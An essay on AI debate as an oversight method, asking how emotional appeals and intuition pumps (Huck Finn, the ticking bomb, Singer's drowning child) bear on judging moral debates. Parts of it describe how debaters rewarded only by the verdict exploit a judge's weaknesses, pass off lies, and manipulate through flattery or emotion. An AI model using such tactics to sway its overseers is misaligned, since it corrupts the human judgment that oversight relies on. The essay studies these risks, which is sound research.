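# Emotional Appeals and Intuition Pumps in AI Debates on Moral Questions

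## What AI debate is, and why ethics makes appeals to feeling hard to exclude

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge picks the winner. The judge may be a person or another AI model, and developers use the verdict to train the debaters or to check their answers. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the procedure in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors do.

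AI systems are harder to supervise when people can't demonstrate a task or judge the result. A person can show a robot how to pick up a block. Few people could steer a robot's joints through a backflip, but anyone can recognise a good one. On harder tasks, an answer's flaws may be too subtle for a person to spot. A second AI system could point them out, but its criticism might also be flawed and need a reply. Irving and colleagues propose continuing this exchange until the remaining dispute is simple enough for a person to settle.

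### How a debate runs

In its simplest form the game has five steps:

1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses (the game is "zero-sum"), so each debater has one aim, to win.

The judge follows a plain-language instruction, such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Developers can train a model by having it debate a copy of itself, much as they train programs to play Go. After training, they can skip the debate and use the answer the model gives before it would begin, hoping the model has learned to give answers it could defend.

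Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and if Alice has no reply, she loses. The debate leaves out many other considerations, such as beaches, flight times and the weather in February. But strong debaters each steer towards the line of argument that serves them best, so the result of one line is evidence about how the others would have gone.

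The mathematical case for debate replaces the human judge with a computer program H, which reads a question q and returns yes or no. H must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, it computes H(q). If one AI system may offer a supporting statement x, the set-up can answer questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), meaning "there is some x that H accepts". If an opponent may then reply with y, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning "there is some x that H accepts whatever the reply". Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". With a polynomial number of turns, perfect debaters can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. One such problem is finding perfect play in a turn-limited game of Go. A weak judge with two strong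 debaters could therefore, in principle, answer questions far too hard for the judge alone.

The judge H in this proof is limited, but it never makes a mistake within its limits. Irving and colleagues list this assumption among the simplifications that later theory should remove. It is a large simplification, because people who judge arguments can be tired, flattered or upset.

Their one experiment used a fallible judge without feelings, an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Two debaters saw the whole digit, one arguing for the true label and one for a false label, and they took turns revealing pixels. With six pixels, the judge's accuracy was 59.4% when the pixels were chosen at random and 88.9% when the debaters chose them. With four, it was 48.2% and 85.2%. On random pixels the judge's mistakes were scattered across the digits, but in debate the successful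 lies clustered on 8 and 9, because it was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because the rules let debaters reveal only inked pixels, so the honest debater couldn't point to a blank spot. Even so, a debater playing to win had found this judge's weaknesses.

The hope that honesty wins rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A liar has to keep a whole story consistent, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. Each debater also chooses its own answer, so the game doesn't force anyone to lie. Irving and colleagues therefore hope that, once neither side can do better by changing strategy, both will tell the truth in the most convincing way they can. By "convincing" they mean that the debaters bring out subtle points and counterpoints, but only the judge can distinguish that from salesmanship,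 because nothing in the reward does.

### The inventors' doubts

Irving and colleagues also tried the game informally with people, who argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and the honest player usually won. They concede that a reader could accept this result and still doubt that debate works for complex moral questions. They ask whether argument can move people away from mistaken moral sentiments. They suggest choosing a subject on which people's unaided answers tend to be biased, then measuring how the bias changes after one, two or three steps of debate.

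Part of the worry is belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. A debate follows a single line of argument, which may depend on a premise that both debaters accept and the judge does not. If the debaters can't persuade the judge to accept that premise, the better answer loses.

Another danger comes from the rule that refuting one of the opponent's points is enough to win an AI debate, however many others there were, whereas a speaker in competitive debate between people is penalized for leaving a point unanswered. Without this rule, a debater could overwhelm the judge with claims, and the debate would no longer stay short. But Irving and colleagues describe a case in which Bob makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading. The judge may be tempted to go on believing the convincing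 one. Their remedy is to give judges explicit instructions.

That remedy fits some questions better than others. In a debate on whether to ban a pesticide, Bob might describe how a poisoned dog dies and cite the number of wells the chemical has reached. If Alice shows that the figure belongs to a different chemical, Bob loses under the rule. Yet the dog's suffering, if Bob described it truthfully, still counts against the pesticide, and a judge who gives it weight is not obviously mistaken. Irving and colleagues see a related difficulty with arguments that add up several pieces of weak evidence. They propose that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only when it is overstated. Moral arguments are often cumulative in this way, but it is much less clear what it would mean to state a confidence level for the dog's suffering.

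### Calm statements, and judges above or below the line

A year later, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and the philosopher Amanda Askell called for experiments in which people play all three roles, since AI systems could not yet argue well enough in prose. (Researchers have since run such debates with language models.) One question they wanted the experiments to answer was whether restricting debaters in some way would make debates easier to judge. People might judge better when debaters stick to calm, factual statements, and worse when debaters try to trigger strong emotions. "Or, counterintuitively, it could be the other way around," they wrote.

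Some evidence supported the second possibility. Irving and colleagues had already cited a finding by Vinod Goel and Oshin Vartanian that strong negative emotions reduced belief bias. That work concerned logical reasoning, where the experimenter knows whether an argument is valid. It suggests that an upset judge isn't necessarily careless, but it can't show that being upset helps a judge see right and wrong more clearly.

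The harm an emotional appeal does may also depend on the judge. Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier. If a judge will correct a bias when someone points it out, an honest debater gains by doing so, and the debate ends up less biased than the judge was. But when a judge welcomes whatever flatters the bias, the winning strategy is to flatter it, and the verdict is worse than the judge's unaided opinion. If this picture is right, debate helps above some threshold of judge ability and does damage below it. Irving and Askell call the model "only intuition". They warn that the zone between helping and doing damage could be very wide, and that the threshold could differ by question, so someone well above it on engineering might fall below it on immigration. Banning emotional language would be one way to lower the threshold to the level of ordinary judges.

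Debate is hard to test in ethics because the experimenter needs an independent source for the right answer, and contested moral questions have no agreed one. Irving and Askell find a partial solution in a study by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who sent about 5,000 résumés to real employers under names that sounded either White or African American. With the rest of the résumé held equal, the name changed the chance of a reply. We can tell that the name should make no difference without knowing which applicant deserved an interview, so an experimenter could add a few steps of debate and see whether the gap shrinks. This kind of test can show that a judge is responding to something irrelevant, but not which verdict is right.

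### A bridge and a prisoner

In a debate about whether a certain bridge will hold a loaded train, the debater who says it won't might describe carriages dropping into the river and passengers trapped under water. The judge would reasonably be horrified, but would be just as horrified if the bridge were sound, so the horror isn't evidence about the bridge's strength. It is relevant to a different question, whether to open the bridge when the engineers are slightly unsure, because that decision depends partly on how bad a collapse would be. On the original question, a rule that confined both debaters to loads and stresses would exclude no relevant evidence.

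The second debate is about whether torture is ever permissible. The debater arguing against it in all cases describes what an interrogator does to a bound prisoner, and the judge is horrified again. If the same rule applies, the debaters may report how long the pain lasts, what injuries it leaves and how often prisoners give true information. The judge can accept all these facts without having decided whether it is wrong to treat a person that way. The judge eventually has to decide whether the treatment is intolerable, and horror may be part of how a person finds that out. It may also be squeamishness, or an effect of how the debater described the scene. In the debate about the bridge, the judge could set the reaction aside without knowing which it was.

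The other side has its own vivid case in the ticking-bomb scenario, where a captive knows where a bomb is hidden and will talk only under torture. The Prindle Institute (2022), an American ethics centre, notes that people often invoke the scenario to justify torturing terrorist suspects, both in politics and in television drama. It also reports the political philosopher Michael Walzer's view that a leader in that position should order the torture while accepting that torture is always wrong. On this view, the leader should feel horror at the order and is right to feel it, but should still give it. A judge who has to name one winner cannot record the answer that the torture is wrong and the leader should order it anyway.

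Some philosophers would reject both stories. As the moral philosopher Jeff McMahan explains, they think intuitive reactions to cases are unreliable guides because they are products of evolution in primitive conditions, further shaped by cultural prejudice and self-interest. But he observes that most prominent critics of the ticking-bomb case accept appeals to moral intuition in general and object to particular examples. These critics dispute which imagined cases (the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls them "intuition pumps") are sound, and a judge in an AI debate on torture would face the same question.

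### Which judgments should count

A moral intuition is a judgment about right or wrong that seems true to someone who hasn't inferred it from an argument. *Intuitionism in Ethics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the term for such a belief or for an "intellectual seeming", about either a concrete case or a general principle. The definition doesn't require a feeling, though the intuition that torture is wrong tends to come with one.

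Philosophers seldom rely on intuitions without screening them first. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) begins from considered judgments, which people make when they have the ability, the opportunity and the desire to decide correctly. He sets aside judgments that people make hesitantly, when they stand to gain, or "when we are upset or frightened", because all of these are likely to be mistaken or to reflect too much attention to one's own interests. A considered judgment need not be an intuition, since a person may have reasoned their way to it.

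He then looks for principles that account for these judgments. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, he may revise either. Someone who holds that torture is always wrong, and also that a leader must protect the city, must revise one of these views or find a principle that explains the exception. Reflective equilibrium is the state in which principles and judgments agree after such revision. In the wide version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* treats as standard, the person must also have weighed rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from outside ethics. This is an ideal that people can approach but, as Rawls himself says, never reach.

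Irving and Askell use the same idea to describe the goal of AI alignment. They define the right answer as the one a person would give if their biases were pointed out and they had all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think, and they see debate as a way to approximate it. They add that real people may not fit the concept neatly. If that is the goal, Rawls's exclusion of judgments made while upset or frightened seems to support keeping debates calm.

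It supports less than that, because Rawls's condition concerns the judge's state, while the proposed restriction concerns the debaters' words. A judge could read a harrowing account of an interrogation on Monday and give a verdict on Thursday, after sleeping, which would satisfy Rawls's condition without removing anything from the transcript.

Rechnitzer and Schmidt (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough*, also dispute the condition itself, arguing against screening judgments for calmness before reflection begins. Emotions, they argue, can draw attention to things that a composed person overlooks or represses, including injustices nobody yet has words for. They would admit emotional judgments and count the emotion as one consideration when deciding whether to keep them. This seems right for a philosopher with years to spend. But they leave open whether screening might be justified as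 a shortcut when time is very short, which they think is rare in moral philosophy but which is normal in AI debate. When Irving and Askell tried debates among colleagues, they capped one transcript at 3,000 words and asked judges to take no more than 15 to 20 minutes. A judge who becomes angry while following two skilled debaters has little chance in that time to discover that the anger was misplaced.

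An emotional appeal raises three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the judge's reaction is evidence, for example whether horror at the interrogation makes it more likely that torture is wrong. The second is whether the debater acted fairly in provoking it. A debater can provoke apt horror unfairly, for instance by describing the prisoner's injuries at such length that the judge never takes in the other side's case. And an engineer who mentions that a train carries 400 passengers, because their weight is part of the load, may frighten the judge without doing anything wrong. The third question is whether a rule can tell such cases apart when both debaters have trained to win under it. A ban on emotive words would stop a debater from writing "butchered" but would allow a flat list of wounds that upsets the judge far more.

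## Huckleberry Finn's sympathy and the case for emotions as moral evidence

Whether a judge's pity or horror can be evidence about right and wrong depends on what such feelings are. Philosophers have often approached that question through the title character of Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884), set on the Mississippi before the American Civil War. Huck, a white boy of 13 or 14, has run away from his violent father and is travelling downriver on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) uses as an example the episode in which Huck decides to give Jim up and finds that he can't.

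As the raft nears the place where Jim will be legally free, Huck's conscience begins to trouble him, because Jim's owner, Miss Watson, never did him any harm and he is helping her property get away. Then Jim says he will save up to buy his wife and children, and will arrange to steal the children if their owner won't sell. Huck is appalled, since the children belong to a man he has never met. He decides to paddle ashore and report Jim, and immediately feels better. But as he sets off, Jim calls after him that Huck is the best friend he ever had, and Huck feels sick. When two men hunting runaways ask whether the man on the raft is black or white, Huck tries to tell them the truth but can't get the words out. He says the man is white, and despises himself for his weakness.

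By sympathy Bennett means any fellow-feeling, such as pity for someone's loneliness or reluctance to bring misfortune on them. He insists that it is a feeling for a person, not a judgment about what one ought to do. He points out that all the reasons in the episode are on the side of conscience. Huck can list what he owes Miss Watson, but he never argues that friendship has its own claims, or that nobody can steal a person because nobody can own one. Jim's words take away Huck's will to turn him in without giving Huck an argument against doing so.

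### Himmler, Edwards and the blank cheque

Bennett compares Huck with two real people. In a speech to SS generals, Heinrich Himmler praised his men for remaining "decent fellows" after seeing hundreds of corpses lying together. Bennett takes this to mean that Himmler felt sympathy but overrode it on principle, and suffered nausea and stomach convulsions as a result. Jonathan Edwards, the eighteenth-century New England theologian, apparently had no such struggle. He argued that any offence against an infinitely excellent God deserves infinite punishment, and that the saints in heaven will watch the damned suffer without pity and enjoy their own bliss the more. Bennett thinks Edwards's morality is worse than Himmler's.

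Bennett's reading of Himmler is probably wrong. Holton points out in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn* that, in the same speech, Himmler restricted decency to people of German blood and called it a crime to worry about the "human animals" he was killing. His stomach trouble went back to at least 1928, long before the murders. If Bennett's reading is wrong, Himmler belongs with Edwards, whose principles met no resistance from feeling. That undermines Bennett's contrast between the two men but does little to weaken his conclusion.

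Huck concludes that he should give up on morality and do whatever "comes handiest". Bennett thinks this a mistake, because principles carry people through the times when they are angry, depressed or mean. Huck missed that a person can keep principles and still revise them, partly by checking them against sympathy. A principle can become impossible to hold once someone sees what it leads to. Bennett's example is the poet Wilfred Owen, whom the First World War changed from an enthusiastic soldier into a virtual pacifist. At the end of his poem about a man choking in a gas attack, Owen rejects as a lie Horace's line that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country.

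But Bennett does not give his sympathies a "blank cheque". He thinks a mother whose sick child screams at the sight of the doctor should usually hand the child over, and that an Allied soldier in the Second World War would have been right not to let the ghastly things he saw make him a pacifist.

He offers no rule for distinguishing that soldier from Owen. One difference may be which claim the feeling bears on. Horror at the gassed man's death counts directly against calling such a death sweet, but much less directly against the claim that the Allies had to fight. That claim depends on what would have happened if they hadn't, which no soldier could see from where he stood. The mother has the same problem, since she can see her child's terror but may not be able to see the illness.

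### What Huck's feeling could have told him

Bennett calls sympathy one of the "valid pressures" on a person's morality but doesn't explain what makes it valid. A bad headache can also make someone abandon a principle. To show that Huck's sickness was a more valid pressure than a headache, one needs an account of how a feeling can be about right and wrong.

On the perceptual theory, an emotion presents its object as having a certain value, much as sight presents a poppy as having a certain colour. Tappolet (2016), in *Emotion and Perception*, bases the theory on several similarities between emotion and perception. People can't decide to feel fear, just as they can't choose to see snow as orange. Things in the world usually cause both emotions and perceptions, and both can be correct or incorrect. Both vary by degree, so intense fear may be appropriate towards a furious bull but not towards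 a mildly irritated cow. Both can persist despite a contrary belief. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines look unequal even to someone who knows they are the same length, and a visitor may fear a caged tiger while knowing that the bars will hold.

In some of these conflicts, the belief is mistaken. Tappolet imagines someone who feels afraid on a street at night and wrongly judges that there is nothing to fear. Similarly, Huck judges that he ought to report Jim but still feels sick about it, and his feeling is correct.

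Tappolet concludes that a value judgment based on an emotion is justified prima facie, meaning that it stands unless something counts against it. In *The Epistemology of Emotional Experience*, Mitchell defends the similar principle that if an emotion directly presents a thing as having some value, that is a reason to believe the thing has it. He credits Sabine Döring, another defender of the perceptual theory, with the point that an emotion presents its content as true whether or not the person would affirm it. If so, Huck had a reason not to betray Jim, although he couldn't have stated it.

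Twain seems to have held a similar view. In a note for an 1895 reading tour, quoted by Holton, Twain proposed that "a sound heart is a safer guide than an ill-trained conscience". At ten, he had watched a man kill a slave by throwing a lump of iron ore at his head. Twain believed the man had a right to do it, yet the killing seemed to him pitiful and "somehow wrong", though he couldn't have explained why. His pity and his sense of wrongness apparently arose together, which is hard to reconcile with Bennett's sharp division between feeling for someone and judging what one ought to do.

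Sentimentalists tie values more closely to emotions. They hold that judging a dog dangerous partly involves judging that fear is a fitting response to it. An emotion is fitting when its object has the feature that the emotion presents it as having. Likewise, calling a betrayal wrong means, at least in part, that guilt or anger about it would fit. *Rational Sentimentalism*, a review of Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson's book of the same name, explains that a joke is funny if it merits amusement, not simply because people laugh. In the same way, betraying Jim could be wrong even if everyone in Missouri felt calm about it. This explains what Huck's feeling would be right about, but he would still need some reason to think that his feelings tend to fit.

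In *The affective dog and its rational tale*, the philosopher Peter Railton (2014) rejects the view that moral intuitions are automatic, push-button reactions. He cites neuroscience suggesting that the affective system, which produces feelings, is a flexible learning system. *Moral Learning* (Railton, 2017) describes such learning in rats. As a rat explores a maze, its brain builds a map. When the rat reaches a fork, activity in the map runs ahead down each path. If the rat turns one way and doesn't hear the food window click open, activity may spread down the other path, and the rat turns back. At rest, its brain even begins to construct shortcuts the rat has never taken.

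Railton argues that people use the same general abilities to learn about one another. They simulate how things are for someone else, form expectations, and correct them when events turn out differently. He sees David Hume as a forerunner because Hume thought sympathy gives a person simulated experience of another's position. This kind of learning doesn't require an inborn moral faculty. It can also lead someone to evaluations that their community doesn't share, so Huck could have learned things from spending time with Jim that nobody in his town would have taught him.

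### Why are you afraid of that dog?

Michael Brady, the perceptual theory's most persistent critic in this dispute, begins by noting that it makes sense to ask someone what justifies their fear of a dog. It would be odd to ask someone what justifies their seeing an oak as a tree, though we might ask how their eyes and brain produce the experience. Brady argues that a visual experience can therefore settle what to believe, whereas an emotion leaves open the question of what justifies it.

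Mitchell replies that it would be inappropriate, and not merely rude, to ask a bereaved woman why she is sad that her mother has died, because her grief seems already justified. He concedes that most emotions do invite the question, and suggests this is because they can go wrong in more ways than sight can. Fear presents a thing as dangerous *to me*, so a person who fears a house spider may be right that it is dangerous to something, such as flies, but wrong about whom it threatens. This makes emotions less reliable than sight, but it doesn't show that they can never settle anything. Milona, in *What Perceptualists Can Say About Reasons for Emotion*, adds that even sensory experiences are open to assessment in a derivative sense.

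Brady's other argument uses sentimentalism against the perceptual theory. If "the dog is dangerous" partly means that fear of the dog is fitting, then anyone who treats their fear as a reason to think the dog is dangerous is also treating it as a reason to think that same fear is fitting, which is circular. Mitchell answers that the reason is the experience of the dog as dangerous, not the bare fact of being afraid, and that in an intelligible case of fear the response also feels called for by the dog. Some people with a phobia lack this feeling and experience their fear as a mere habit.

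This reply seems to me to establish less than it needs to, because unjustified anger usually feels called for too. It may give an emotion some weight as evidence, but only the kind an unchecked appearance has.

According to Monteleone's *Emotional Insight*, a review of Brady's book of the same title, Brady's alternative is that emotions matter because they "capture and consume" attention. A quick, crude appraisal turns a person towards a possible danger or insult, and the emotion then keeps their attention on it while they look for reasons. Someone terrified of a lion notices its claws and teeth, which are the evidence that it is dangerous. The fear was a stand-in for that evidence. Once the person has understood the danger, the fact that they are afraid adds no further evidence of it.

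The lion suits Brady's argument well because it is easy to say what makes a lion dangerous. Huck already knew the corresponding facts about Jim, who trusted him, had a wife and children, and would go back to slavery if caught. On Brady's account, these facts were evidence, but Huck had no sense that they counted against reporting a runaway. If his sickness supplied that sense, it did more than stand in for facts he hadn't yet noticed. Brady could answer that Huck wouldn't have needed the sickness if he had fully understood why those facts matter. That may be true, but Huck had to answer the slave hunters on the spot, without the understanding he might have reached later.

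Monteleone himself objects that attention held by an emotion can also be biased. A dangerous driver who gets angry when another driver honks at him is looking for someone else to blame rather than trying to understand what happened, and his anger helps him find evidence. Monteleone accepts that emotions can lead to understanding when the person already wants the truth and has some skill in looking for it, but he doubts that the emotion provides the motive.

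### Feelings with an upbringing

Huck's upbringing shaped his sympathies as well as his conscience. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, notes that in the chapter Bennett relies on, when Jim talks of freeing his family, Huck feels no sympathy for the wife and children but a good deal for the stranger who owns them. Near the end of the book, with Jim locked in a cabin, Huck joins his friend Tom Sawyer in dragging out an easy rescue for three weeks as a game. They let rats bite Jim and hide a piece of brass in his food, which badly damages his teeth. Huck is pleased with how well the brass worked. Clarke concludes that Huck's moral principles often shape his sympathies, so his sympathies are a poor check on those principles.

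Holton admits that he doesn't know what to make of the closing chapters, where Twain seems to have dropped any careful portrait of Huck's mind. One can set them aside and the sympathy for the slave owner remains. It also creates a difficulty for the perceptual theory, since from the inside Huck's pity for the owner was presumably much like his pity for Jim. Tappolet allows for error by requiring favourable circumstances, in which nothing interferes with the emotion. With colours, people know what to check, such as the lighting. With sympathy they might check for tiredness or a bad mood, but an upbringing is harder to step outside. (Debunking arguments, which discredit an intuition by its origin, press this point hardest against disgust.)

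Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, largely accepts Railton's account and asks when learning produces good intuitions. Learning needs good data, meaning cases representative of those a person will later have to judge, and a good trainer, meaning feedback in line with the right values. Someone who learned to fish in the Caribbean may do well in the Mediterranean but badly on the ice in Manitoba. Huck had plenty of experience of Jim and, as far as the episode shows, little of Jim's children, and his feedback came from his town. That fits the pattern of his sympathies on the raft rather well, but it doesn't fit the incident with the brass.

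Greene thinks moral intuitions are fairly reliable for getting along within a group. He trusts them much less in disputes between groups with rival values, where training may just strengthen each side's loyalties. Many questions people would want to put to an AI debate are disputes of that sort.

### Fitting, and good to feel

A person can also misjudge an emotion by confusing whether it is fitting with whether it is morally right to feel it. As Yao recounts, D'Arms and Jacobson warned against this confusion in 2000. A racist joke may be funny even though it is wrong to be amused by it. Inferring that it isn't funny because one shouldn't laugh is what D'Arms and Jacobson call the moralistic fallacy.

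Edwards comes close to this when he writes that the saints will know it is "not fit" to love the damned, since God has no love or pity for them. But people in eternal torment may be pitiable even if God would disapprove of pitying them. Himmler's claim that concern for his victims would be a crime can lead to the same mistake. Debaters can make it in either direction. A debater who tells the judge that only a monster could hear this story unmoved has given a moral reason to feel pity, but no evidence that the pity fits. Nor does an opponent show that the pity is unfitting by replying that a responsible judge should not be sentimental.

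### What a debater does by arousing sympathy

Suppose two AI systems debate whether Huck should report Jim, before a judge from Huck's town. The debater defending Jim describes him on the raft, working out how to buy his children out of slavery. Bennett makes a similar appeal when he asks readers to picture Himmler's policy as families walking to what they think are bath-houses while loudspeakers play *The Merry Widow*.

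If the perceptual theory is right, the debater is offering evidence, roughly as someone might take a doubter to a window to look. But the judge has only the debater's description to go on. Tappolet grants that an emotion, unlike sight, always depends on some other state, such as a belief or something imagined. If Jim has no children, the judge's pity for a separated father responds to nothing real. The description may also be true but one-sided. This judge, like Huck, may pity the owner too, so the other debater can offer the same kind of evidence.

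A sentimentalist would treat the appeal as an implied claim that Jim merits sympathy. The debater then has to show why he does, and if Brady's circularity argument works, the judge's feeling can't be part of the proof. Some accounts of manipulation use the same standard, so that an appeal is manipulative when it arouses an emotion its object doesn't merit.

For Brady, a debater who makes an emotional appeal is directing the judge's attention to evidence. The appeal succeeds if the judge can afterwards name the facts that matter, and the judge could then set the feeling aside without losing anything. Monteleone's worry is serious here, however, because a judge absorbed in Jim's story has less attention left for the reply, and the debater who told the story has no reason to direct the judge's attention there.

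On Railton's account, with Greene's conditions added, sympathy is evidence when the judge has had experience with enough people in something like Jim's position and honest feedback about how things went for them. A judge without that experience may react just as strongly, but then the debater has neither given the judge evidence nor directed the judge to any.

Debaters also learn from experience. Greene retells Railton's story of a defence lawyer in a murder trial who senses that her meticulous case isn't persuading the jurors, drops her detached manner, speaks from the heart and wins. Railton uses the story to show how much knowledge an experienced person's feelings can reflect. But her years in court had taught her, at least in part, what moves a jury, and that would have helped her just as much if her client had been guilty. An AI debater whose only reward is the verdict learns only what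 moves its judge.

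## Singer's drowning child and how intuition pumps work

Huck was reacting to a man he had lived with on a raft, but moral philosophers more often ask readers to react to someone imaginary. Their best-known example is a child drowning in a shallow pond. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Singer (1972) used this example to argue that people in rich countries act wrongly when they buy clothes they don't need instead of giving the money to famine relief.

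He was writing in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war in East Bengal had turned at least nine million people into refugees. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, and donors had so far given about £65 million. His argument has four steps:

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
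3. By giving to relief organisations, people in rich countries can prevent such suffering and death without a sacrifice of that kind.
4. So they ought to give, and it is wrong not to.

Singer doesn't argue for step 1, and tells readers who reject it that they need read no further. Step 2 is the main principle. A sacrifice counts as comparable if it means causing something comparably bad, doing something wrong in itself, or failing to promote a comparable good. The strong version may require people to give until giving more would cause them and their dependants as much suffering as it would prevent. Singer also states a weaker version, which he thinks is enough to support his conclusion about Bengal: if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, we ought to do it. Even under this version, it is wrong to buy clothes just to look well dressed instead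 of giving the money to famine relief.

Singer introduces the drowning child only after stating both versions of his principle. If he walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning, he ought to wade in, because muddy clothes are insignificant and the child's death would be very bad.

### What the child adds to the principle

Singer presents the pond as "an application" of the principle, not as a premise. Without it, the argument would have the same premises and conclusion, but readers would have less reason to accept step 2. They can easily agree with a claim about comparable moral importance without much thought, then doubt it later. The example of the drowning child makes it hard to deny that people sometimes have to help a stranger when doing so requires little sacrifice.

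Singer's principle covers far more than the pond case. Narrower rules, such as "rescue anyone dying in front of you" or "help when nobody else can", would also require saving the child. Singer has to rule these out before he can use the pond case to argue that we must help people in Bengal.

To argue that distance doesn't matter in itself, Singer appeals to impartiality and hardly uses the pond. He says that anyone who accepts impartiality can't discriminate against people merely because they are far away. He grants that distance may once have mattered indirectly, because people could better judge what their neighbours needed, but he thinks expert relief workers and fast transport have removed that excuse.

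To address whether the number of possible helpers matters, Singer returns to the pond and adds bystanders who have noticed the child but are doing nothing. He thinks that simply asking whether they lessen his obligation shows that they don't. The case does more than illustrate his view, because one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that the presence of other people always lessens an obligation, whereas no single example could establish a principle about every preventable harm.

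Singer also considers the argument that because £5 from everybody would be enough for the refugees, nobody has to give more than £5. Without relying on the drowning child, he makes the logical point that this would follow only if everybody were actually going to give, which they aren't.

### Dennett's criticism and praise

Dennett (1980) introduced the term "intuition pump" in *The milk of human intentionality*, a reply to the philosopher John Searle. Searle had imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following a program's instructions for answering Chinese messages. His answers look fluent to people outside, but he understands none of them. Searle argued that if running the program doesn't make the man understand Chinese, it can't by itself make a computer understand Chinese either (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*).

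Dennett objected that Searle relied on "ill-gotten gains", meaning intuitions that came from a misleading description. But in the same passage, which the essay *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping* reproduces, he wrote that he loved using intuition pumps himself. Dennett (1996), in *Intuition Pumps*, admits that his first use of the term was derogatory. He lists Plato's cave, Descartes's evil demon and Hobbes's state of nature as examples. He calls such stories the real legacy of the history of philosophy, although he knows of no philosopher who thinks any of them is a logically sound argument.

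Dennett could both criticise and praise intuition pumps because they all work by leaving out details. This helps a reader see the point if the details are irrelevant but misleads if they matter, and a misled reader may feel just as sure. People remember the story in either case. According to The Tablet's *Should you save a child in danger?* (2026), people ask Singer about the pond so often that he compares them to fans demanding that the Rolling Stones play "Satisfaction" at every concert.

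Dennett recommends checking whether a story is misleading by varying its details, or "turn[ing] all the knobs", as advised by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, his co-editor on *The Mind's I*. If changing a seemingly irrelevant detail makes the intuition disappear, the intuition probably came from that detail. Dennett and Hofstadter listed at least five knobs for the Chinese room, including the size of the system and the speed at which the man works. Hofstadter thought that Searle's phrase "bits of paper" led readers to imagine a program many orders of magnitude too small. In his commentary he misquoted it as "a few slips", and Searle protested that this completely misrepresented his argument. Dennett replied that if such a tiny change could determine whether the thought experiment worked, readers ought to know that.

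### Varying the pond

Unger (1996), in *Living High and Letting Die*, compares the pond with a second case. In the Shallow Pond, you are on your way to give a lecture, see the child, walk on to keep your clothes clean, and the child dies. Unger says almost everyone finds this abominable. In the Envelope, UNICEF writes to ask you for $100. You correctly believe that over thirty more children will soon die if you don't send it, and you throw the letter away. Almost everyone thinks you did nothing wrong. How people behave fits that judgment. In 1993, UNICEF's American committee sent appeals to over four million people whose records suggested they were unusually generous, and slightly under 1% responded to each mailing.

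The Envelope differs from the drowning child case in several ways at once. The children are far away, there are more of them, other people could help, you can't see anyone dying, and you would be sending money instead of getting wet. In an AI debate, a debater could present the two cases as if they differed only in distance, and a judge who overlooked the other differences would attribute the whole change in intuition to distance. A fair variation test changes only one of these features at a time.

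**Distance.** In *Intricate Ethics* (2007), the philosopher Frances Kamm uses a pair of cases to isolate the effect of distance. In both, many children are drowning, only you know, and you can save one of them by putting $500 into a machine that operates rescue equipment. The pond is next to you in one case and in a distant part of the country in the other. Kamm thinks the duty is stronger when the pond is near, and takes this as evidence that distance can matter in itself. Her view still allows for some duty to the distant child. However, making the cases this precise also makes them strange, and Dennett warns that thought experiments become less useful the further they depart from reality. A reader may doubt that the distant machine will work, which would weaken the reaction for a reason unrelated to distance.

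**Number of victims.** Suppose ten children are in the pond and you have time to save only one. Few people would conclude that you may walk on because nine will die anyway. Yet Unger thinks people reason something like this when they throw away the envelope. He calls it "futility thinking", the feeling that helping a few people is pointless when so many will still be in need. If he is right, adding victims weakens the reaction only when the others seem like an endless crowd, and it is hard to see why that should make the one child you can save less important.

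When Singer adds bystanders to the drowning child case, they do nothing, and he admits that people feel less guilty when others have also failed to act. The case changes if the bystanders start to help. Singer accepts that help other people have given, or can be expected to give, is relevant because it affects how much still needs doing. A careless description that mentions only the presence of other people would therefore treat at least two different cases as one.

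Suppose a different child is drowning in the pond every morning, and you are always the one passing. An online *Study Guide* to Singer's paper lists repeatability among the objections to his argument. Ruining one suit isn't a morally significant sacrifice, but giving up your job to stand beside a pond may be. Singer's weaker principle requires every rescue if we apply it to each one separately, but it allows the rescuer to stop at some point if we add the sacrifices together. The stronger principle allows much less rest, and Singer accepts that, as the world is, we ought to be working full time to relieve great suffering. He sees no reason to count this against his view rather than against our ordinary standards.

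Repetition weakens the comparison with famine relief more than the other three changes do. In the original story, the rescuer saves one child on one afternoon and then has nothing left to do. Someone who gives to famine relief is never finished, because another appeal will arrive next month. The pond case may still show that the first donation is a duty, but it is little help in deciding whether the fiftieth is one too.

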